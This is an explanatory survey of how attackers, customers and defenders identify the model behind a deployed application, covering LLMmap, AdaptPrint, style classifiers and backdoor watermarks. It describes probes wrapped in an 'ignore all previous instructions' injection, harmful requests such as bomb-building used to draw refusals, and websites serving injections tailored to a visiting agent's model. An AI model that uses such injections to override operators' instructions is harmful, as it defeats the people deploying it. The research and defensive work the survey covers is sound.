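# Behavioral fingerprinting of deployed language models by attackers and defenders

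## What does it mean to fingerprint a deployed language model?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people use one through a company's software, such as a customer-service chat or a coding assistant, which passes their words to the model and returns the reply. The company may not say which model it uses, and what it does say may be false. Fingerprinting is the attempt to identify the model from the system's behavior. A fingerprint is a pattern in that behavior that distinguishes one model, version or surrounding piece of software from others.

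The person doing the fingerprinting usually has only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it does) or its internal activity. Companies have ordinary reasons for keeping the model's name private, including easier upgrades and less exposure to attacks that work on one particular model (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026, *AdaptPrint*). *AdaptPrint* also says that outsiders want to know the name because an attacker can then tailor an attack to the model, and a model's owner can find out whether a service is breaking the model's license.

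### The precedent in operating systems

Network administrators and intruders have long fingerprinted computers. Nmap, a widely used network scanner, sends a remote machine up to 16 probes and uses the replies to identify its operating system. A probe is an input or situation chosen because different systems respond to it differently. Nmap's probes exploit ambiguities in the standards for internet traffic, which programmers have had to resolve for themselves when writing networking code. One probe is a packet with none of the usual control flags set. Another sets both the flag that opens a connection and the flag that closes one, which is a contradictory request.

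The replies differ in small ways unrelated to the machine's purpose. For example, a reply includes how much data the machine is ready to receive, and operating systems send more than 80 different values for this, according to Nmap's documentation. The order of the optional fields also varies, because the standard does not specify one. Nmap compares the whole set of attributes with a database of more than 2,600 known fingerprints, each with a vendor, system, generation and device type, according to its *OS Detection* page. If nothing matches exactly, Nmap can offer near-matches with a confidence percentage, and a user who knows what the machine runs can submit a new entry.

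Language models have quirks of this sort too. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked several models twenty times each to pick a color of the rainbow. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash always picked red, while GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude-Sonnet-5 always picked blue. These preferences were presumably unintended, but they are stable enough to tell the first pair of models from the second.

The wording of a question can determine whether it distinguishes one model from another. When Yan and colleagues asked four models which animal is the most iconic symbol of Africa, all four answered "lion" in all twenty trials, so the question could not tell them apart. When the models were asked to choose one African animal from the same list, GPT-5.6-Luna chose the giraffe every time, Kimi-K2.6 still chose the lion, Claude-Sonnet-5 mostly chose the elephant, and Gemini-3.7-Flash mostly chose the zebra.

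### The task, and why it is harder

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, a fingerprinting tool that takes its name from Nmap, gave the problem a formal statement. In slightly simplified notation, a user sends a query $q$ to an application and receives an output $o$, where

$$o \sim s(M(q)).$$

Here $M$ is the unknown model, $s$ stands for the unknown deployment settings, and $\sim$ means that $o$ is a random draw from the possible outputs. The fingerprinter wants to identify $M$ with as few queries as possible.

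The deployment settings include the sampling settings, which control how random the output is, and the system prompt, a hidden set of instructions that the operator puts in front of every conversation. They also include retrieval, in which the application looks up passages in a collection of documents and hands them to the model along with the question. (The notation makes $s$ look like a wrapper around a finished answer. In fact the system prompt and the retrieved passages go into the model together with $q$, so it is better to read $s$ as everything the operator has decided about how the model runs.)

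A machine gives much the same reply each time Nmap sends it the same packet. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and, in most applications, picks among them partly at random, so its fingerprint is a set of frequencies. In the test with the African animals, Claude-Sonnet-5 output "giraffe" in 2 of 20 trials and GPT-5.6-Luna in all 20. If those counts reflect the true frequencies, a single "giraffe" is ten times as likely to come from GPT-5.6-Luna as from Claude-Sonnet-5, and three independent ones are a thousand times as likely. Twenty trials are too few to estimate the frequencies precisely, but the example shows how fairly few repeated queries can compensate for the randomness.

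Repeating a question doesn't remove the influence of the system prompt. Suppose the application belongs to an elephant sanctuary and its hidden instructions tell the model to bring every conversation round to elephants. GPT-5.6-Luna might then answer "elephant" every time, and each further reply would make the fingerprinter more confident of the wrong model. Li and colleagues point out more generally that when the system prompt is much longer than the question, it may affect the reply more than the question does. Retrieval adds a further complication, since each question can bring up different passages, and the reply then depends partly on documents the fingerprinter has never seen.

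Asking a model for its name is the equivalent of what network engineers call "banner grabbing", which works on some services. Pasquini and colleagues found it unreliable for the models they tested. Only a small subset correctly identified themselves, mostly by family and not by version. Others gave confident wrong answers: SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct identified itself as GPT-3, and Qwen2-7B-Instruct named DeepMind. These errors usually occur because developers train models on text that other models generated. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt.

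### Family, version, harness and susceptibility

"Which model is it?" can mean several things, and a method that works for one meaning may not help with another. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) argues for distinguishing between a model, a model family and a deployed agent configuration.

A family is a line of related models, such as Meta's Llama. A version is one particular release, such as gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09. Versions can be very similar. The LLMmap study, for example, includes two releases of Microsoft's Phi-3-medium that differ in how much text they can take in at once. A family can also include models from different companies. Abacus.AI made Smaug-Llama-3-70B by further training Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so the model is a Llama by ancestry but not by vendor. To interpret a figure for "family accuracy", readers need to know whether the researchers grouped models by ancestry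 or by vendor.

The harness is the software that gives a model tools, instructions and a control loop, turning it into an agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are harnesses. The same harness can run many models and the same model can run in many harnesses, so identifying one does not identify the other. Some behavior depends only on the harness, such as how long an agent waits before giving up on a slow command.

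Susceptibility is how often a given kind of attack succeeds against a deployed system. Attackers ultimately care about susceptibility, but it is not an identity. The guide to Nmap's *Remote OS Detection* explains that a software version number does not always show whether a machine has a particular flaw, because distributors often add security fixes to old versions without changing the number. Identification can still rule out some flaws. If a flaw exists only in versions 7 to 9 of the Solaris operating system, a machine running Solaris 10 does not have it. Operators of deployed language models can also make fixes that a version number would not show, by adding filters or stricter instructions without changing the model.

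### Active, passive and blind observation

In active fingerprinting, the observer chooses the model's inputs. LLMmap does this when it sends a chatbot eight prepared questions and analyzes the answers.

Passive fingerprinting observes a system without probing it. The tool p0f, according to its *README*, recognizes operating systems from packets that machines send anyway, for instance when they visit a web page. It generates no extra traffic, so the other side cannot detect it. A passive observer of a language model reads text that somebody else requested. McGovern and colleagues, whose work *LLMmap* discusses, found that model families differ in the words they use. Someone with a batch of machine-written product reviews could look for such differences without querying the model.

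Blind fingerprinting is harder still, because the observer sees only the effects of the model's actions, not its text. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to a defender whose server an AI agent is attacking. The defender sees the usernames and passwords the agent tries and the commands it runs, but not the conversation in which the agent chose them, which stays on the attacker's machine.

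Controlling a model's input is separate from seeing its output. The defender in that example is both blind and passive. A website that makes a visiting agent answer multiple-choice questions, as in the CAPTA study, chooses the questions but sees only which options the agent submits.

### Closed sets, open sets and chance

Closed-set identification always returns a name from a fixed list of models, even when the right model is not on it, which can easily happen because new models come out every few weeks. Open-set identification can enroll new models later or report that none match. LLMmap's open-set version converts a model's replies into a list of numbers and stores it with the model's name, so users can add a model by adding an entry, much as they do in Nmap.

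The usual measure of success is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the first-ranked candidate is the right one. It means little without the number of candidates, because random guessing would be right 2.4% of the time among 42 equally common models but 25% of the time among four equally common harnesses. Accuracy can also mislead when some candidates are more common than others. If nine out of ten services in a test ran the same model, a program that always named that model would score 90% without telling any models apart. Some studies also report top-5 accuracy, which counts a success if the right model is anywhere among the first five. Random guessing among 27 candidates would score 18.5% on that measure.

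*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) distinguishes identification, which selects the most likely model from a registered set, from a service audit, which tests whether a live service remains consistent with its provider's claims. An audit can err by accepting a substitute as genuine or by rejecting the genuine model. A single accuracy figure does not show which error is more common, and a customer needs to know this before accusing a provider of fraud.

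### Fingerprints and watermarks

The preference for red or blue is a natural fingerprint because it existed before anyone looked for it, whereas a watermark is a signal that somebody adds deliberately. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction. To identify an unknown system by its fingerprint, one compares its behavior with that of known systems and judges how similar they are. One checks for a watermark with a secret key.

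Some watermarks slightly bias the choice of words in a model's text so that a detector can later recognize it as machine-written. Others are built into the model itself. An owner can train a model to give a set reply to a secret trigger phrase, then try the phrase on any service suspected of running a stolen copy. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several such schemes, including Instructional Fingerprinting, whose trigger survives further training of the model. According to *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), training in a trigger inevitably makes the model somewhat less useful.

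The terminology is inconsistent. Instructional Fingerprinting calls its mechanism a fingerprint, but Liu and colleagues point out that other researchers call the same kind of mechanism "backdoor watermarking". Here "fingerprint" means a natural fingerprint, a pattern the model already has, unless the text says otherwise. Only someone with influence over the model or its output can add a watermark. An attacker, a customer or a website has no such influence and must rely on natural fingerprints. They can do this without anyone's cooperation, but their conclusions are probabilistic.

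### Injections, decoys and filters

Prompt injection is text put in a model's input to make it follow someone else's instructions. The attacker enters a direct injection, while an indirect injection arrives through a third party such as a web page, according to Cisco's explanation of the terms in the US government taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

A honeypot is a decoy system that records whoever interacts with it. Spitzner's *Honeypots* (2003) defines it as a resource "whose value lies in unauthorized or illicit use". Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so almost any contact is suspicious.

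A honeynet is a network of such decoys, built for intruders to break into (Schneier, 2001, *In War Against Cyberspace Intruders, Knowledge Is Power*). Its machines are usually real computers behind a gateway that lets attackers in but limits the harm they can do to anyone outside.

A honeytoken is a decoy item, such as a fake password, whose use raises an alarm. A Symantec article (2003) gives the example of a fake hospital record for "John F. Kennedy". An employee who opens it is most likely snooping.

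A guardrail is a separate filter that checks a model's inputs or outputs. It can disrupt fingerprinting as well as attacks, because it may block an odd-looking question before the model receives it.

Decoys were used to mislead fingerprinting tools long before language models. Spitzner describes Honeyd, a honeypot program that forges replies to scanners such as Nmap so that an ordinary computer looks like a Cisco router or a Windows web server.

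### Who fingerprints whom

The same techniques serve people with opposed interests, who work under very different constraints. A customer can send as many questions as the budget allows. An attacker has reason to identify the model quickly, because too many questions may draw attention. If the model is publicly downloadable, the attacker can then perfect the attack on a private copy, where the target can't see it. A website has only the few moments of an agent's visit, but it gets a great many visits. Yan and colleagues cite a count by the security firm DataDome of more than 6.6 billion requests from AI agents in one month of spring 2026.

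| Who fingerprints | Whom | What they can observe | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An application with a hidden model | Replies to questions the attacker chooses | To pick or prepare attacks that suit the model |
| Customer | A provider selling access to a named model | Replies to the customer's own queries | To check that the provider serves the advertised model |
| Defender | An attacking AI agent | Requests and commands that reach the defender's machines | To learn which model and harness the attacker uses, and to follow them across attacks |
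| Website | A visiting AI agent | Clicks, timings and submitted answers | To adapt what the agent sees, which can include manipulated content or a prompt injection suited to its model |

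## How can a few questions identify the model behind an application?

LLMmap identifies the model behind a chat application from its replies to eight fixed questions. It passes the replies to a small neural network, trained on replies from known models, which outputs a model's name. Pasquini and colleagues posted the method in 2024 and presented it at USENIX Security in 2025.

### What makes a good question

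A useful question has to meet two requirements. Different models should answer it differently, and any one model should answer it in much the same way whatever its operator has done to the deployment settings. Pasquini and colleagues write the first requirement as a search for the question

$$q^* = \arg\max_{q \in Q} \; \mathbb{E}_{v,v' \in L}\big[\, d\big(M_v(q),\, M_{v'}(q)\big) \big].$$

Here $Q$ is the pool of candidate questions, $L$ is the set of model versions, $M_v(q)$ is the output of version $v$, and $d$ measures how far apart two outputs are. The formula takes pairs of versions, averages the distance between their outputs, and picks the question with the largest average. The second requirement is

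$$q^* = \arg\min_{q \in Q} \; \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \in S}\big[\, d\big(s(M_v(q)),\, s'(M_v(q))\big) \big],$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are two deployment settings from the set $S$, for instance two different system prompts. This time the model stays the same, and the best question is the one whose answers change least.

A useful question gets consistent answers from the same model and different answers from different models. Four models always answered "lion" when asked for Africa's most iconic animal, so their answers to that question can't be used to tell them apart. A request for a short story would probably have the opposite problem, because two models would write different stories, but so would one model asked twice.

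LLMmap uses several kinds of questions. Some ask for facts about the model, such as the size of its training dataset. Models often make up the answer, but the made-up answer tends to differ between versions. Other questions ask for something harmful, which developers train models to refuse. The wording of the refusal varies by model. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, tends to restate the harmful task, while GPT-4o does not. Refusals are also stable across applications, because a system prompt about gardening or banking contains nothing that would change how the model refuses.

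Mild ethical or political questions, such as whether climate change is real, also draw on this safety training. They produce a proper answer instead of a short refusal, which gives more text to compare. Another group of questions uses odd input, such as a greeting that switches from French to English to Spanish, where even the language of the reply is a clue. Strings of random characters did poorly on their own but sometimes helped when combined with other questions.

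Three of the final eight questions are wrapped in a prompt injection, a run of stray brackets followed by an order to ignore all previous instructions. The injection is meant to cancel the operator's system prompt so that the reply depends more on the model. Wrapping the question about the model's creator raised accuracy by 4%. Wrapping harmful requests helped little because the refusals were already stable.

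Pasquini and colleagues began with about 50 candidates, some handwritten and some generated by ChatGPT. The two formulas describe what they wanted, but they selected the questions by trial. They trained a classifier on each question alone and kept the question that gave the highest accuracy. Then they tried adding each remaining question to it, kept the best addition, and continued until they had eight. This "greedy" search requires training about 370 classifiers, while testing every possible set of eight would require more than 500 million. The search can miss the best set, but it avoids redundant questions, because a question that repeats what the others already reveal adds no accuracy.

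| LLMmap's question | Family |
|---|---|
| Who created you? (with injection) | Identity |
| How to build a bomb | Harmful request |
| Size of the training dataset | Facts about the model |
| True or false: climate change is a pressing global issue | Mild ethical or political question |
| Date at which the training data ends | Facts about the model |
| Which model are you exactly? (with injection) | Identity |
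| A greeting in French, English and Spanish | Odd input |
| Is 9/11 real? (with injection) | Mild ethical or political question |

### Why asking for the name is not enough

Two of the eight questions ask the model what it is, but the answers are too unreliable to replace the other six questions. Models from 2024 often gave a wrong name, and current ones still do. Yan and colleagues asked 25 recent models "What model are you?" ten times each. Only 20 of the 250 replies gave the exact model, and all 20 came from Gemini-3.7-Flash and MiniMax-M3. Another 141 were correct but vague. For example, four Qwen models answered just "Qwen" in 39 of 40 trials.

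The remaining 89 replies were wrong, and 63 of them named another company's model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered "gpt-4o-mini" in all ten trials, and Claude-Sonnet-5 answered "GPT-5" in all ten. These counts assume that each service ran the model named in the request. Wrong answers tend to name the best-known companies. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that misnamed their maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

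Some models do better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. They named the right family in 314 of 320 trials, but never the exact model. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the four, got its family right every time, so Claude-Sonnet-5's answers show that a later release may identify itself less reliably than an earlier one.

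Repeatedly asking a model for its name doesn't reliably identify it either. In *Invisible Traces*, Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025) automated the questioning. One model wrote questions designed to extract the name, a second scored each reply from 1 to 3 for how much it revealed, and the first revised its questions until a reply scored 3 or the attempts ran out. This identified the right model in only 31.6% of cases. The scoring rules help explain the low accuracy, because any explicit model name scored 3 and the second model could not check whether the name was correct.

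LLMmap can use the name a model gives for itself even when the name is wrong, as long as the answer is consistent and distinctive. Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4, while the Phi-3-medium models correctly answered "Phi", so the wrong answer helps tell these closely related models apart. Google's Gemma models replied that they could not reveal anything that might compromise their "internal architecture", an answer that Pasquini and colleagues saw from no other model. An application that answers "gpt-4o-mini" today might be running that model or DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a few more questions could determine which.

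"Who created you?" was the most reliable question of this type. System prompts affected its answers less than those to "What's your name?", presumably because operators often rename an assistant but seldom invent a new creator. A model can also get only one of the two answers wrong. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists a model's misidentifying itself and misidentifying its developer as different types of confusion.

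Identity questions are easy to spot, so for AdaptPrint, Li and colleagues instruct their question generator to avoid them and to write requests that a real user might send.

### From replies to a name

Nmap can look up a machine's replies in a table because they hardly vary. LLMmap needs a classifier that recognizes a model even when the wording changes. It processes the replies as follows:

1. An existing text-embedding model turns each question and each reply into a list of 1,024 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
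2. A layer of the network joins the question's list to the reply's list and compresses the result to 384 numbers.
3. A small transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models, takes in all eight compressed lists together. It can therefore learn patterns that span several replies, such as a particular refusal combined with a particular cutoff date.
4. The transformer outputs a single list of 384 numbers that summarizes the whole exchange.

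The part that needs training has about 8 million parameters and takes up 30 megabytes, so it runs on an ordinary computer. The network receives the question along with the reply, so it can handle paraphrased questions, which is useful if an application blocks the original wording.

In the closed-set version, a final layer converts the summary into a score for each of 42 known models. The open-set version uses the summary itself as a signature. During training, the network sees pairs of exchanges. It learns to produce similar signatures when both come from the same model under different settings, and dissimilar ones when they come from different models. To identify an unknown application, LLMmap compares its signature $u$ with each stored signature $x$ by cosine similarity,

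$$\cos(u,x) = \frac{u \cdot x}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert},$$

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The closest entry in the database supplies the name. Adding a new model means asking it the eight questions, preferably under several settings, and storing the average signature. Nobody has to retrain the network.

### How accurate LLMmap was

Pasquini and colleagues tested the tool on applications they simulated. Each application combined one of the 42 models with a system prompt, sampling settings and sometimes a template for retrieval or step-by-step reasoning. About 80% had no such template, which was meant to reflect how rare these templates were at the time. They built 75 training applications for each model.

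They split the 60 system prompts into two halves, one for training and one for testing, and did the same with the templates and sampling settings. This was stricter than only keeping identical applications out of both sets. Memorizing how a model answers as a banking assistant would not help a classifier, because the banking prompt used in training would not appear in testing.

| Test | Accuracy |
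|---|---|
| Closed set, first three questions | about 90% |
| Closed set, all eight questions | 95.3% |
| Open set, model included in training | 91% |
| Open set, model left out of training but in the database | 81.2% |
| Open set, ten newer models added to the database | 81.7% |

Guessing would score 2.4%. Accuracy levelled off after eight questions.

The fall from 91% to 81.2% matters most in practice, because the lower figure applies when a user adds a newly released model to the database. Even that figure could have been too high, since all 42 models had influenced the choice of questions. But the result was almost the same for the ten newer models, which had influenced neither the questions nor the network. Recognizing that a model is missing from the database is a separate task. An added classifier, based on the distribution of distances to all the stored signatures, got this right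 82.3% of the time.

Of the 42 models, only Llama-3-70B-Instruct had an identification accuracy clearly below 90%, at about 85%. LLMmap mainly confused it with close relatives such as Smaug-Llama-3-70B, a version of it that Abacus.AI trained further. Such a mistake could be harmless to an attacker if both models share a weakness, but it would be serious for someone trying to establish whether a company had broken a license.

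The effect of further training on a model's fingerprint depends on what the training changes. Pasquini and colleagues compared five modified versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the original. The closest was a version altered to stop refusing harmful requests, since it still answered most other questions as before. The most distant was UltraMedical, which was further trained on medical data. It now named OpenAI as its developer and phrased its refusals differently.

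These models are now old. The newest of the original 42 date from the summer of 2024, and the ten added later had all come out by the end of that year. The figures show that eight questions can distinguish dozens of models under varied system prompts, but not how well LLMmap would do against today's models. LLMmap also scored lower when other researchers tested it on services they had simulated themselves.

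### How the evidence adds up

The gain from three questions to eight reflects a general rule about combining uncertain evidence. In an invented example, an application runs one of three models, A, B or C, each equally likely at the start. The fingerprinter asks a question and gets an answer that A gives 80% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. A second question gets an answer that A gives 70% of the time, B 20% and C 60%.

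| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| How often the model gives the first answer | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability after the first answer | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| How often the model gives the second answer | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Probability after the second answer | 82% | 9% | 9% |

Each update multiplies every model's current probability by how often that model gives the observed answer, then rescales the results to total 100%. After two answers, A has $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$, while B has $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$ and C has $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$. A's share is therefore $0.56/0.68$, or 82%, even though neither answer was conclusive on its own. The second answer was nearly as typical of C as of A, but the first had already removed most of C's probability. A question that looks weak on its own can therefore be useful if it separates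 two candidates that the other questions leave tied.

The multiplication assumes that, for any given model, one answer does not affect the chances of another. A hidden system prompt like the elephant sanctuary's breaks this assumption.

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, uses this rule with no neural network at all. The questions ask for one word, such as a smell, a poet or a villain. Parikh asked each of 94 models the same 96 questions eight times and counted the answers. Most models agree on most questions, but the exceptions repeat: a model that answers "petrichor" where others answer "lavender" is likely to do so again. A candidate model's score adds up one term for each of the $k$ answers received:

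$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{n_i + 0.1}{N_i + 0.1\,V_i}.$$

For the $i$-th answer, $n_i$ is the number of times the candidate gave that same answer during profiling, and $N_i$ is the total number of answers it gave to that question. $V_i$ is one more than the number of different answers the panel of models gave to the question. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so without the 0.1, a single answer that the right model never gave during profiling would have probability zero and rule that model out, however well its other answers matched. With the 0.1 and the six profiling samples per question that Parikh used in the main test, an answer that one model always gave and another never gave favors the first by 61 to 1.

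Ten random questions, asked once each, identified the exact model 54.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 78.2% with twenty questions and 92.5% with forty, compared with 1.1% for guessing. The models tested included some as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so the approach works on much newer models than those in LLMmap. But these tests used no system prompt. In a smaller test on 14 of the models, adding one lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points, and a made-up persona lowered it more than a generic instruction to be helpful.

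Parikh also compared the rule with simpler ones. With forty answers, the full calculation was 92% accurate, while counting how often the answers matched each model's most common answer was 76% accurate. The less common answers, which the simpler count ignores, evidently contain much of the information.

Choosing questions greedily helped here too. Ten selected questions, asked twice each, reached 81.1%, while ten random ones reached 67.5%. But when Parikh ran the selection separately on two halves of the data, only four of the first ten questions were the same. Many different sets evidently work about equally well, so LLMmap's eight questions are probably not special either.

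### Recognizing a model from ordinary prose

Special questions are efficient, but everyday requests can also identify a model. Pasquini and colleagues found that about 30 of them, picked at random, could also reach 90% accuracy. A passive observer cannot choose any of the requests.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each and tested it on 1,000 more. It identified the model behind a single reply 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles*, the researchers themselves were right only 60% to 70% of the time when they tried to tell just two models apart.

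Sun and colleagues tested what the classifier relied on by altering the texts in different ways and training a new classifier on each altered version.

| What remained of the reply | Accuracy among five models |
|---|---|
| Everything | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with a placeholder for the text | 73.1% |
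| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation by another model | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |

Models differ mostly in word choice. Scrambling the word order lowered accuracy by only about six points beyond the loss from removing punctuation and formatting. The distinguishing words are often ordinary ones. ChatGPT favored "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favored "according to" and "based on". A simple classifier using only the frequencies of single words and word pairs reached 85.5% accuracy. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues had already found, in *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints*, that simple classifiers needed only slight differences in the frequency of words and parts of speech.

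Models also differ in their technical vocabulary. In a comparison that Scientific American published, Gemini used the phrase "high blood sugar" 158 times and ChatGPT used it 25 times. ChatGPT used "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar", and Gemini did the reverse.

Vocabulary cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy stayed above 90% even when paraphrasing or translation replaced the original words. Models must also differ in what they include. When Sun and colleagues had another model describe the replies, it called ChatGPT's detailed and explanatory, and Claude's direct and limited to essentials. Summarizing the replies removes much of that difference, which fits the sharp drop in accuracy to 58.1%.

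Style distinguishes different companies' models better than it distinguishes versions of the same model. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the classifier's accuracy was 59.8%, against 25% for guessing. A model can also pick up another model's style by training on its output. The classifier could tell Llama's and Gemma's output apart 96.5% of the time after the two models were trained separately. When Sun and colleagues trained both base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy fell to 59.8%, against 50% for guessing.

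A closed-set classifier can give misleading results when the true model is not among its candidates. In a related test that left Grok off the candidate list, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's replies to ChatGPT. An investigator who saw only that output might well have concluded that the service was running an OpenAI model.

Adding more models and changing the subject matter makes the task harder. In *FDLLM*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 90,000 texts from 20 models, half in English and half in Chinese, and adapted a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to identify the source. It achieved a macro F1 score of 96.6%, compared with about 74% for the best earlier detector. F1 combines the share of a model's texts that the detector identifies with the share of its attributions to that model that are correct, and macro F1 averages the scores with equal weight for each model. The detector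 most often confused models from the same family, such as GLM4 and GLM4-Flash.

The same detector scored only 49.9% on answers to questions from Quora, well above the 5% expected from random guessing but far too low to justify accusing anyone. Fu and colleagues point out that different models often give very similar answers to popular questions, and that the Chinese versions of the questions were machine translations. Training on the Quora material and testing on the original texts gave an accuracy of only 19.4%.

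Sun and colleagues saw no such collapse. Their classifiers kept at least 88% accuracy when trained on one of four collections of prompts and tested on another, but they had to distinguish only four models, each from a different company. A style classifier's reported accuracy therefore depends heavily on which models are in the list and on how closely the test text resembles the training text. Rewriting also lowers performance more when the classifier was not trained on rewritten text. Translation cut FDLLM's F1 score by 54.5%, but did less damage to Sun and colleagues' classifiers, which had been retrained on the translations.

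FDLLM can learn to recognize a new model from 50 sample texts in under 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. It recognized four models added this way with 95.6% accuracy.

### Combining questions with prose

Someone who can both question an application and read its everyday output doesn't have to choose between the two. Bhardwaj and Mishra call questioning "static" fingerprinting and reading ordinary output "dynamic" fingerprinting, which correspond roughly to active and passive. They trained LLMmap's network on 14 models for the static part. For the dynamic part they trained a text classifier, ModernBERT, on the same models' replies to 5,000 ordinary prompts. Each produces a probability for every candidate model. If a candidate gets probability $p_1$ from the special questions and $p_2$ from the style classifier, the final estimate is the weighted sum

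$$p = w\,p_1 + (1-w)\,p_2.$$

The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the special questions count. With a weighted sum, unlike the multiplication in the worked example, one classifier cannot rule out a candidate by itself. If the style classifier gives the right model a probability near zero, that model can still rank first because of its answers to the special questions. However, agreement between two moderately confident classifiers strengthens the result less than it would in a product.

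With ten replies for each method, LLMmap's questions alone identified the model behind 74.4% of 1,000 simulated applications, and the style classifier alone identified 79.4%. Combining them raised accuracy to 86.5%, which means the two methods often failed on different applications. Even with one reply for each method, the combination reached 80.5%, higher than either method alone with ten. Adding the automated interrogation about the model's name did not improve accuracy.

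The combined method identified the correct model family at least 91.8% of the time for each of the eight families tested, which suggests that many of its remaining errors were between versions of one family. Each simulated application used a single model, but Bhardwaj and Mishra note that real services may send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a larger model, or have one model edit another's output. The answers to the eight special questions and the sample of everyday replies could then come from different models, and combining them would mix two fingerprints and make identification harder.

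## How well does identification work on realistic services?

LLMmap identified the right model for 95.3% of the applications its developers simulated. When Li and colleagues later tested it on newer models behind longer, more specialized system prompts, it was right only 36.6% of the time. Their own method, AdaptPrint, scored 80.6% on the same services. The two LLMmap figures come from tests with different models, prompts and reference answers, so not all of the drop is due to weaknesses in LLMmap.

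### Starting from the service's own answer

A long system prompt can change the answers to LLMmap's fixed questions enough to make the comparison with known models unreliable. AdaptPrint instead takes an answer the service has given and looks for the candidate model most likely to have produced it.

Li and colleagues first checked this idea on four small open models. Each model wrote 50 answers as an assistant for Docker, a tool for packaging software. They then calculated how probable each answer was under each of the four models, and an answer was generally most probable under the model that had written it. Outsiders usually can't get these probabilities from a commercial service, so AdaptPrint compares texts:

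1. A helper model writes a request that suits the service. For a shopping assistant, it described a couple with different tastes in coffee and little counter space, and asked which of two espresso machines they should buy.
2. AdaptPrint sends the same request to every candidate model, with a neutral system prompt and the randomness turned down to zero, and compares their answers with the service's.
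3. It cuts the service's answer partway through, tells each candidate that a network problem interrupted its own answer, and has it continue. It then compares the continuation with the rest of the real answer. It does this for three cut points and keeps the two best scores.
4. The helper model writes a follow-up question about something in the service's answer. The service and the candidates all answer it with the earlier exchange in view, and AdaptPrint compares the results.

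Like LLMmap's questions, the request has to distinguish between models while getting fairly consistent answers from each one, so it leaves the model some room for judgment, but not too much.

The continuation and the follow-up are meant to reduce the influence of the hidden system prompt. The candidates aren't given this prompt, but the service's answer reflects it. A candidate that continues a medical assistant's cautious answer will probably stay cautious, so the remaining differences should depend more on the model than on the prompt.

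Each comparison of a service's text $x$ with a candidate's text $y$ gives a score

$$A = \tfrac12 \cos(x,y) + \tfrac12\, \frac{|G(x)\cap G(y)|}{|G(x)\cup G(y)|}.$$

The first half compares the two texts' meaning, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The second half compares their wording, using the fraction of their distinct n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words) that they share, where $G(x)$ is the set of n-grams in $x$. For example, "reset the router first" and "restart the router first" each contain three two-word runs and share two of the four distinct ones, so the fraction is 0.5. AdaptPrint gives equal weight to the direct comparison, the two best continuations and the follow-up, and ranks the candidates by the total.

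The wording half of AdaptPrint's formula penalizes differences in length. Xiaomi's mimo-v2.5 writes long answers, and AdaptPrint identified it less often than any other target. When Li and colleagues changed the formula to ignore the extra length, AdaptPrint identified mimo-v2.5 in 13 of 18 cases, but its overall accuracy fell to 32.4%.

### What the reference answers have to match

Li and colleagues took one model from each of 12 companies and ran each under 18 prompt configurations, giving 216 simulated services. The candidate list had 27 models, including the 12 targets. AdaptPrint used three opening requests per service, which meant six queries to each target.

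LLMmap and ZeroPrint both need a library of reference answers. ZeroPrint measures how answers change when a question changes slightly. Li and colleagues tried two libraries. The general library held each candidate's answers under a single all-purpose system prompt. The larger library held answers from every configuration except the one being tested, but covered only the 12 target models. To keep the comparison fair, they also cut AdaptPrint's list to those 12.

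| Method | General library, 27 candidates | Many-prompt library, 12 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptPrint (no stored library) | 80.6% | 87.0% |
| ZeroPrint | 48.1% | 78.2% |
| LLMmap | 36.6% | 57.4% |
| Random guessing | 3.7% | 8.3% |

AdaptPrint's 6.4-point gain comes only from the shorter list. ZeroPrint gained 30.1 points and LLMmap 20.8. A shorter list may help weaker methods more, but most of these two methods' gains probably came from the better library. A model's answers as a general-purpose assistant poorly predict its answers as a medical one. The larger library sometimes contained a very close match, since its 18 configurations included two medical assistants and several assistants for programmers.

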